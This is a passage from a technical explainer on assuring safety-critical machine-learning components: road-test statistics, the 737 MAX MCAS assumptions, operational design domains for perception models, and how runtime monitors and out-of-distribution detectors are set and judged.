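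The formula does not depend on how the component works, so it applies to a learned component as well as to a written program. But it has conditions:

- The events must be independent and their rate constant. A hundred cars with the same detector that drive into the same sunset may all fail together, which tells the team much less than a hundred separate failures would.
- The test driving must be representative of later use, with the same mix of roads, weather and traffic. Miles on dry motorways are little evidence about icy side streets.
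- The system must stay unchanged. If the team updates the software halfway through, the earlier miles describe a different car.

### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance driven in road tests, nearly all of which rely on further assumptions. The supplier Continental funded their work and employed some of them, so they had a reason to want shorter tests. They still concluded that no alternative could fully replace road testing and that none of the ten was both widely accepted and fully worked out.

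| What the team does | What it has to assume or accept |
|---|---|
| Allows for hazardous events that end harmlessly | It knows how often such events lead to harm |
| Counts a more frequent warning sign and estimates how often it leads to the hazard | That proportion also holds for the new system |
| Tests redundant channels separately | The channels have no weakness in common |
| Lowers the confidence or the safety margin | A bad system may pass more often |
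| Reviews the results continuously during the test | It has set the test's thresholds at least as strictly as the criterion |
| Adds knowledge from earlier systems | The new system behaves like them |
| Drives difficult routes and corrects for this | It knows what makes them difficult and how rare those conditions normally are |
| Extrapolates from near misses to accidents | Both follow the same statistical pattern |
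| Converts old recordings to what new sensors would have seen | The conversion is accurate and traffic has not changed |
| Tests selected scenarios on a track or in simulation | The scenarios cover real traffic, and nothing unexpected happens between them |

The method in the first row uses the same three factors as the hazard analysis, but as probabilities. Suppose a car is close behind in one of every 5 false brakings, one in 10 of the drivers behind fails to stop, and one in 4 of these collisions injures somebody. Then one false braking in 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 causes an injury, so the permitted rate of false braking is 200 times the permitted rate of injuries, and the required test distance falls from 3.9 million miles to about 19,500. But if half of the drivers behind fail to stop, a car that only just meets the limit on false braking will cause five times as many injuries as the criterion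 allows, and the test will not reveal this.

The second method works well when the warning sign is common. For example, emergency braking software often predicts a collision that doesn't happen, but only some of these false predictions make the car brake. The team can count the false predictions over a fairly short driving distance. To learn what share of them leads to braking, it may need recordings from older cars. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to adjust the result if the new car behaves differently.

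To include earlier knowledge, the team needs Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior, which describes how likely it thinks each possible failure rate is, and updates the prior with the test results. A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely and gives the same distance as the formula. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near zero. In the example with deaths, it would cut the distance from 275 million miles to about 176 million without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an agreed way to include earlier knowledge.

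Continuous review mainly helps when events occur, because the team can keep driving instead of restarting the test. It can also shorten a test without events, but at 99% confidence this would mean accepting a more than 92% chance that a system as good as the team hopes to have built would fail.

Many researchers expect testing selected scenarios to become the most important method. There is no agreed way to convert scenarios into miles, and no accepted threshold for how many scenarios are enough. The method also relies on smoothness. If the car stops for a pedestrian at 40 km/h and at 50 km/h, the team assumes that it will stop at 45 km/h. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this assumption does not hold in general, and a survey that found no method for ensuring that it does. This gap is especially serious for learned components, because their safety argument already depends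 on smoothness.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX depended on an estimate of controllability, in this case how pilots would react. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't.

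Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it at once with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore rated the hazard "major", two classes below "catastrophic". These assumptions agreed with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Boeing also tested these assumptions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing did not simulate the causes of an unwanted activation, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. In a real aircraft, a faulty sensor also makes the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings.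 When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots repeated the evaluation in a simulator and the rating stayed the same.

When Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about 5 seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This cycle repeated more than 20 times in 6 minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few nose-down movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

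On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor. The crew discussed the switches that disconnect the stabiliser motor and apparently used them, as the procedure requires. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. The flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again, and all 157 people on board died.

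The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault, with the same 20-degree error, and landed safely. The captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it for good. The procedure worked, but even this crew countered several movements before using it. The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights reacted differently, and that none of the reactions matched Boeing's assumptions.

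A high reading from either of the two sensors was enough to activate MCAS. On all three flights the sensors differed by at least 20 degrees, so simply comparing them would have revealed the fault, and MCAS could have stayed off. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, a single failure should not prevent a safe landing. Because one bad sensor could activate MCAS, the design met this principle only if pilots could be relied on to deal with the result. Assuming that they could made the input check seem less necessary than it was.

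NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that Boeing and the FAA had both misjudged how pilots would behave (AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019). FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on what happens when several alerts go off together. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. Boeing told investigators that it used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. The NTSB's recommendations extend the review to most other passenger aircraft (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

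## How are the limits of a learned component's inputs specified?

The limits on a learned component's camera images are harder to write down than the limits on a pressure gauge's readings, which take only a few numbers. Fog, a bent sign or a low sun may make an image difficult to interpret, and the camera does not output a number for any of them.

### Situations and signals

ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI, requires a team to define a component's input space, the set of inputs the component has to handle. A worked example from the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), divides this space into two parts. The semantic input space describes situations in the world, including the types of road, sign and weather. The syntactic input space describes the data that reach the component, including image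 size and resolution.

An input can be inside one part and outside the other. A sharp, full-size picture of a snow-covered sign is syntactically correct, but it is outside the semantic space if the team never planned for snow. A picture of a clean sign on a clear day, taken by a camera with dead pixels, is inside the semantic space but syntactically incorrect.

Ordinary software can check much of the syntactic part. In Hawkins's example, a program evens out the lighting, removes noise and resizes each picture before the learned component receives it. The program can also reject pictures that are too dark or too noisy, and the car may then go into a safe state. Checking the semantic part during operation is much harder, because the program would have to recognise the situation from the same picture, which may be unreliable.

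### From the whole system to the component

For cars, the operational design domain (ODD) usually describes the whole driving system, and engineers derive test scenarios from it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving at night in the rain, defined as a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with rain and cloud both above zero. This is a logical scenario because it contains ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one starting value, such as 11 p.m. and 4 millimetres of rain per hour, so that a tester can run it. Scenarios are a good basis for testing a vehicle, but they don't specify how many rainy images to collect for training a component.

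*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data. It describes an operational design domain by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where it matters, how often the values occur. Some parameters concern the environment, such as air temperature or image blur. Others concern the aircraft, such as its altitude or its state of health, for instance whether the component must still work after a sensor has failed.

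Aircraft engineers already divide a system's requirements among its parts, and Kaakai and colleagues divide the domain in the same way. Their example is a learned component that works only during take-off. Its domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 (airspeed divided by the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. If the team has too few recordings of take-offs below sea level, it restricts the trained model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, and the ordinary software around the model has to handle airports below sea level. A model's domain can also be wider than the aircraft's, to leave a margin.

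They then classify data by its relation to the domain:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
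| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the stated ranges, but outside if the team had listed another parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

Novelties are the most troublesome. In the last row, both numbers are within their ranges, but temperature is missing from the list of parameters, so the model responds as it would at Mach 0.225 and gives the wrong answer. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect a novelty during operation, because engineers who knew the parameter mattered would have listed it. They therefore put most of the effort into finding the right parameters before release. An inlier is also hard to recognise, although comparing it with an independent source can reveal the error.

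The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and reserves "operational design domain" (ODD) for the learned component, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Car engineers use "ODD" for roughly what EASA calls the operational domain. EASA expects developers to trace each parameter of the component's ODD to a counterpart in the operational domain where one exists, but a parameter such as image contrast may have no direct counterpart in a description of the weather.

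The component's ODD needs finer detail because the team uses it to choose the training data, to check that the data are complete, and to decide how the component should respond to out-of-distribution inputs. EASA sets these objectives without prescribing methods. Its guidance is still developing, and it released the latest version of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for a 10-week consultation.

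### A stop sign, from the road to the dataset

Hawkins's example covers every step from the vehicle to the data. ISO leaves the hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so work on the component starts with the result of that analysis. In this example, the result is a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide that number by the number of stop signs they expect in that distance to get the permissible probability of missing any one sign.

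The component examines single video frames, so it gets many chances to detect each sign. How far away it must start depends on the car's highest assumed speed and its braking in the worst assumed road conditions. From these factors, Hawkins derives three requirements:

- The component detects a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
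- Where there is no stop sign, it refrains from reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame, which appears to be what the slightly ambiguous wording means.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under 6 seconds, during which a camera taking 30 frames per second would record about 170 frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten given frames in a row would be 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 10 trillion. But a sign behind a branch may stay hidden for most of the approach. If 20 signs each appear in the same number of frames, a detector that finds 19 of them in every frame and never finds the other also reaches 95%. The requirement therefore protects drivers only under the operating assumption that misses are spread across the signs.

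The team then translates the requirements into a measure it can use in training. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which combines the share of reported signs that are real, the share of real signs that the detector reports, and how well its boxes fit. The fit of a box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 20 pixels square and the detector's box is 5 pixels too far to the right, they share 300 pixels and cover 500, so the fit is 0.6.

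The mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. No fixed formula derives this number from the figures of 95% of frames and 1.2 metres. As Hawkins notes, the team has to justify the threshold, for instance by calculating the error in metres that a badly fitting box represents. Two detectors with the same score can also fail differently, because one may miss more signs while the other reports more false ones.

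The detector must reach 0.90 across six features of the environment:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30 or 60 degrees |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These requirements determine what data the team needs. In the example, the car will drive in the UK, but the data consists of about 52,000 pictures of 43 classes of traffic sign, taken in Germany.

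| Data requirement | How the team checks or meets it |
|---|---|
| The pictures represent what the car's camera will record | The camera was a different one, but with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removes pictures of signs that do not apply there |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | The team trains the people who draw the boxes and checks a random sample |
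| Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of pictures | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
| The pictures show each viable combination of the six features | Too few show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones |

Some of these checks are weaker than the requirements. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, and merging the wildlife warnings stops the detector from learning to tell them apart. The six features also omit the side of the road on which signs stand, which is mostly the right in Germany and the left in the UK. This difference may not affect the detector. If it did, it would be a novelty as Kaakai and colleagues use the term, but it would not appear in the table of features.

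The team trains many candidate detectors, keeps those that meet the requirements and chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People who did not work on the development then assemble a separate set of images for verification. They include extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In the haze test, which simulates fog, the chosen detector kept a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

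That figure measures a change to the picture, so engineers still have to work out what visibility in metres it corresponds to. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report this to the vehicle's developers. The developers may then narrow the ODD of the whole vehicle so that the car can operate only up to a certain level of fog.

### More combinations than pictures

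The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Spread evenly, 52,000 pictures would give about 30 per combination. But a detector that recognises a stop sign in dense fog may not recognise a speed limit sign in the same fog. Covering every combination for each of the 43 classes would split the pictures among 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 cases, an average of only 0.7 per case.

Even if no two pictures fell into the same cell, 22,304 cells, or 30%, would be empty. The team also sets aside a fifth of the pictures for internal testing, which leaves about 41,600 for training and raises the empty share to 44%. The real share would be higher, because most people drive and take pictures in ordinary weather. The team therefore needs synthetic data to cover every cell. In Hawkins's example, they add fog with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. They check random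 samples of the AI-generated pictures, since a detector trained on unrealistic rain may fail in real rain.

Hawkins's data requirement is more modest. It covers only viable combinations, which may exclude bright sunlight in dense fog, and it does not require each combination for each class. However, in explaining completeness, he says that the features should be present "for all classes". If that means each level of each feature must appear separately with each of the 43 classes, the 21 levels give 21 × 43 = 903 cells, which 52,000 pictures could easily fill. But a dataset that fills all 903 cells may still contain no picture of a damaged stop sign in heavy rain at night.

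### Why a list of ranges admits too much

An ODD written as a list of ranges permits every combination of the values in it. If the team tests the detector under ideal conditions and then changes one feature at a time, it covers 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16 of the 1,728 combinations. The list also permits the other 1,712, including heavy rain, dense fog and darkness around a half-hidden, badly damaged sign, although the team tested these values individually and may never have tested them together.

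Some of the extra combinations are harmless because they never occur. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, an altitude with no runways. Other combinations are physically possible but unsafe or untested.

Christensen and colleagues use "taxonomy" for the list of parameters and their ranges, and "ontology" for the relations between the parameters. For example, a car may be able to drive at 100 km/h and to turn within a radius of 10 metres, but doing both at once would require a sideways acceleration of nearly 8 times gravity. An engineer can write down a rule relating speed to turning radius because the physics is simple. Christensen and colleagues consider many other relations, such as those that depend on the weather, almost impossible to define in advance.

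### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Their alternative is to calculate the domain from records of conditions already known to belong to it. Each record contributes a value between 0 and 1, called its affinity, to the points around it:

a<sub>i</sub>(x) = exp(−½ · d<sub>i</sub>(x)²)

Here x is the condition in question, and d<sub>i</sub>(x) is its distance from record i, in units of a width chosen for that record. The affinity is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. Records with close neighbours get wide zones, while isolated ones get narrow zones. The affinities of all N records combine as follows:

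a(x) = 1 − (1 − a<sub>1</sub>(x)) · (1 − a<sub>2</sub>(x)) · … · (1 − a<sub>N</sub>(x))

Two records with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if the result reaches a threshold. The team decides what share of future valid records may fall outside the domain, for example at most 10%, and sets the threshold using records that it kept out of the calculation. If the team also has records of forbidden conditions, the method shrinks the zones that reach those records.

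Christensen and colleagues tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 records for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. Earlier work had established the true domains. The researchers generated a million test points for each part, some inside the true domain and some outside.

More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the true domain. Accepting every point would have given 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. But with the 10% threshold, the method accepted only 59% and 46% of the valid points, respectively. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true domains, so a system restricted to the calculated domain would often have to stop working in conditions it was designed for.

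In another experiment, the researchers tested combinations by removing all records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They then measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from this gap. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the remaining records, accepted 55% of them. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when the researchers also supplied the removed records as forbidden conditions. A separate range for each input would presumably have accepted all of them, because values such as 200 feet and 5 seconds each occur in other records.

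The result is sensitive to the threshold when there are more parameters. In an artificial example with five parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the domain. With thresholds set from held-out records, the method excluded at least 93.6% of the points outside the domain in each of three artificial domains, including one with five parameters.

Christensen and colleagues also stress that the calculated domain shows where records are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. An unsafe condition that pilots often meet stays inside the domain unless somebody labels it as forbidden. The researchers did not test mislabelled records or a change in conditions between development and use. The method also cannot supply a missing parameter, so if nobody recorded the temperature, the take-off in warm air would still look normal.

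### Different limits for different manoeuvres

A component's tolerance for bad images may also depend on what the car is doing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model for driving. It takes camera images and language as input and produces an action, which is a planned path of 64 points, along with a written explanation. Both researchers work for NVIDIA and used its driving dataset.

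One study altered the images in 1,996 recordings of real driving in eight ways: four levels of random noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. This gave 15,968 comparisons with the unaltered recordings. For noise, the study set the limit at the highest tested level at which the average error of the planned path stayed less than 15% above its normal value. The tested levels were 10, 30, 50 and 70, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

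The limit was 50 for all recordings together and varied between individual manoeuvres. The last column below gives the percentage of tests with very large changes to the path, counting only tests in which the alteration changed the model's explanation.

| Manoeuvre | Recordings | Noise limit | 95% confidence interval | Very large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |
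| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Responding to a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is too strict for four of the six manoeuvres with at least 30 recordings. They suggest that strong contrast keeps traffic lights visible through heavy noise, whereas following a vehicle requires precise distances.

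The evidence for different limits is weak, however, because all seven confidence intervals include both 50 and 70. For the classified recordings together, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 metres, only 5 millimetres above the permitted 2.209, so the overall limit was 50 rather than 70. The 15% allowance is also relative to the model's normal error. It permits about 20 centimetres of extra error in lane keeping, where the normal error is 1.31 metres, and about 47 centimetres in right turns, where it is 3.11 metres. Some manoeuvres may therefore look more tolerant of noise because the model was less accurate on them to begin with.

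The finding about severity is more useful for writing an ODD. The model tolerated at least as much noise at stop signals as in lane keeping, but when its explanation changed, a very large change in the path was about four times as likely at stop signals. Across all tests, whether or not the explanation changed, very large path changes occurred in about 2.9% of the stop-signal tests and 0.8% of the lane-keeping tests. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose two entries for each manoeuvre, a noise limit and a maximum share of severe failures. They did not measure collisions or traffic violations, so large path changes are only a proxy for danger.

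Fog caused the most trouble at stop signals and when passing, while heavy noise caused the most when moving around an obstacle. Even two entries may therefore be too few, as each manoeuvre may need a separate limit for each kind of disturbance. The study covered one model and applied one alteration at a time, so it did not test combinations such as noise in fog.

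## Can a running system tell that an input lies outside its limits?

If a car may drive only when visibility is above 60 metres, it must be able to detect when fog reduces visibility to 50. A runtime monitor does this. It is a separate check that runs during operation and raises an alarm when an input, an output or an assumption is out of bounds. A range check on a pressure gauge is a simple example. Monitoring a learned component that uses a camera is less direct, because no instrument measures whether the component is about to make a mistake.

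### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Conditions such as position, speed or rain, against stated limits | A condition that nobody listed |
| Out-of-distribution detector | How far the input differs from the training data | Familiar-looking inputs that the component gets wrong |
| Uncertainty estimate | How sure the component is of its output | Confident mistakes |
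| Consistency check | Whether independent channels agree | Mistakes that the channels share |

ODD checks are the closest to traditional engineering. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, a poster by Torens and Gupta from the German Aerospace Center, suggests limits on altitude, lighting, weather and location. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a component that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Its limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a bank angle of no more than 10 degrees. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply these values, so a bad picture would not affect the check. But the ODD also requires clear daylight without rain or fog, which the monitor couldn't check because the dataset had no weather records.

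Out-of-distribution detectors compare the input with the training data. Much of the groundwork for aviation comes from a 2020–2021 study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, reissued as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests, so a monitor first reduces them to a few. Dario and colleagues use brightness, saturation, the randomness of the pixel values and the amount of edge detail. Their monitor raises an alarm if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures.

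A picture with unusual brightness is unusual, but an unusual picture can have normal brightness, since a car park can be as bright as a runway. Cima and colleagues also warn against correcting a picture before checking it. A very dark picture can pass a brightness check once a program has brightened it, even though brightening doesn't restore the missing detail. A more elaborate method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input.

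The component itself can supply uncertainty estimates. Many networks attach a confidence to each answer, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Cima and colleagues report that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, although engineers can correct the confidences after training. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Neither method is reliable on unfamiliar inputs, because engineers calibrate both on familiar ones.

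Other monitors check values inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer before the output whenever the component correctly found the runway in a training image. Their third monitor raises an alarm when the values fall outside the recorded ranges. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific test. Researchers first identify the internal features the component uses to calculate its answer, and the monitor discards the answer if those features are absent. This could catch a normal-looking image that produces a confident answer based on the wrong features.

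### Setting the threshold with split conformal prediction

Most of these monitors produce a score that is higher for more unusual inputs, and engineers must choose the score that triggers an alarm. Split conformal prediction sets this threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known upper limit.

1. Take n familiar inputs that played no part in training, and calculate the score of each. These are the calibration scores.
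2. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate, a.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds it.

The method assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, which means that all orders of the n + 1 inputs are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks. The probability of a false alarm is therefore:

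(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). Ties between scores can only make alarms rarer.

With 99 calibration scores and a = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new familiar input triggers an alarm only if its score ranks 96th to 100th among the 100 scores, which has a probability of 5 in 100. This result does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on how the component works.

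The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. If the scores are independent, there is a 90% chance that a monitor calibrated on one set of 99 has an actual false-alarm rate between about 2% and 9%. More calibration scores narrow this range. The 5% is also an average over conditions. If a tenth of the driving is at night, the monitor could raise false alarms on 2% of daytime pictures and 32% of night-time ones and still average 5%.

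Exchangeability is an operating assumption too. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 99 frames from one drive are much weaker evidence than 99 frames from separate drives. A guarantee based on summer calibration data doesn't extend to winter. Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold during operation, but they give a different guarantee.

The calculation also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch unfamiliar inputs. A monitor could ignore the camera and use a random number as its score. It would meet the 5% limit exactly but catch only 5% of the unfamiliar inputs, because they would get the same random scores as everything else. Catching more depends on how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which can't be measured by calibrating on familiar data alone.

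### The cost of a 1% false-alarm rate

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 360 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor detects 90% of such frames, it also raises about 3 correct alarms an hour, which means fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

Reducing false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of 1 in 36,000 inputs. Split conformal prediction can guarantee that rate only with at least 35,999 calibration scores. With fewer, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score to use as the threshold.

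The monitor could instead raise an alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would reduce them from 360 an hour to about one in 28 hours. But a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably still be there in the next frame, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting would also delay the detection of real problems by a few tenths of a second, leaving less time to respond.

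### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar input

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if, with enough data, some algorithm comes as close as desired to the best detector its model can represent. The algorithm must do so at the same guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

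According to one impossibility theorem, if familiar and unfamiliar data can occur in any combination, no model that can draw the line between them in more than one way can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. This is because the same input can belong to either group.

For example, low-contrast pictures might make up 10% of the familiar pictures and all of the unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the pictures in operation are unfamiliar, a monitor that rejects low-contrast pictures wrongly rejects 9.9% of all pictures, while one that accepts them wrongly accepts 1%. If half of the pictures are unfamiliar, the error rates are 5% and 50%. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar pictures are, but the training set is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from it which choice to make. Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a performance measure that does not depend on how common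 unfamiliar inputs are.

The second theorem covers cases without any overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, the model has some setting that labels it unfamiliar.
- The model has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly it can divide a set of points.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs the model can accept as familiar.

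Ordinary neural networks generally meet the second condition, which normally makes learning from examples possible. It isn't enough for detecting inputs outside the system's limits, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the data can't show whether the inputs in a gap are familiar or unfamiliar.

Detection can become learnable again if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but in the simplest case the model must also be able to represent practically every way of dividing the inputs into two groups. This is impractical even for 10,000-pixel greyscale images, of which there are 256<sup>10,000</sup>. The theory is more encouraging when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. A monitor for a road camera may well recognise that an X-ray image is out of place, but a familiar street in strange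 light is much harder to detect, and a car is much more likely to encounter it.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find these results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a single amount of data must be enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the second definition. This makes detection possible in principle, but a team that doesn't know which case it faces still can't tell when it has enough data.

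### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still make mistakes as a safety monitor, because the component may handle an unfamiliar picture correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain pictures that the trained component gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards the component's wrong answers. Its experiments on popular datasets showed that rating monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar data can be misleading.

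Dario and colleagues applied this standard to their runway monitors. They trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as correct only if its box fitted the runway with a score of at least 0.7 on the measure used in the stop-sign example. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. In the table below, the middle three columns are shares of all pictures, and the last column is calculated from them.

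| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Four picture properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, and they mostly caught different ones. But they also rejected so many correct answers that the error rate among the accepted pictures fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting pictures at random would have left it at 20.2%, so the first two monitors hardly did better than chance on this test.

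That comparison is a little unfair. The ODD check correctly rejects a picture taken outside the domain even if the network finds the runway, because nobody has shown that the network is safe there. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification, and they conclude that the system would reject too many pictures for safety-critical use.

The results changed when the same pictures were damaged with five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. With the weakest random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of the pictures. The monitor of picture properties caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting almost every picture, including the 68% that the network had handled correctly. The monitor of internal values caught only about an eighth of the errors. With medium frosted blur, which imitates a picture taken through frosted glass, the network was wrong on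 38.6% of the pictures, and the monitor of picture properties caught less than a sixth of those errors. Testing only with noise would therefore have greatly overstated this monitor's ability to catch errors.

To judge a monitor by the errors it catches, a team needs test images on which the component fails, labelled with the correct answers. It can't collect these images for situations nobody has foreseen.

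### Comparing a camera with a laser scanner

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested a consistency check and an anomaly detector on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. One learned component interpreted camera images and another interpreted laser scanner data. The consistency check compared the type, distance and size of the objects they reported, but only within a safe zone around the car that grows with the car's speed. Without this restriction, harmless differences in their reports of distant objects would have set off constant alarms.

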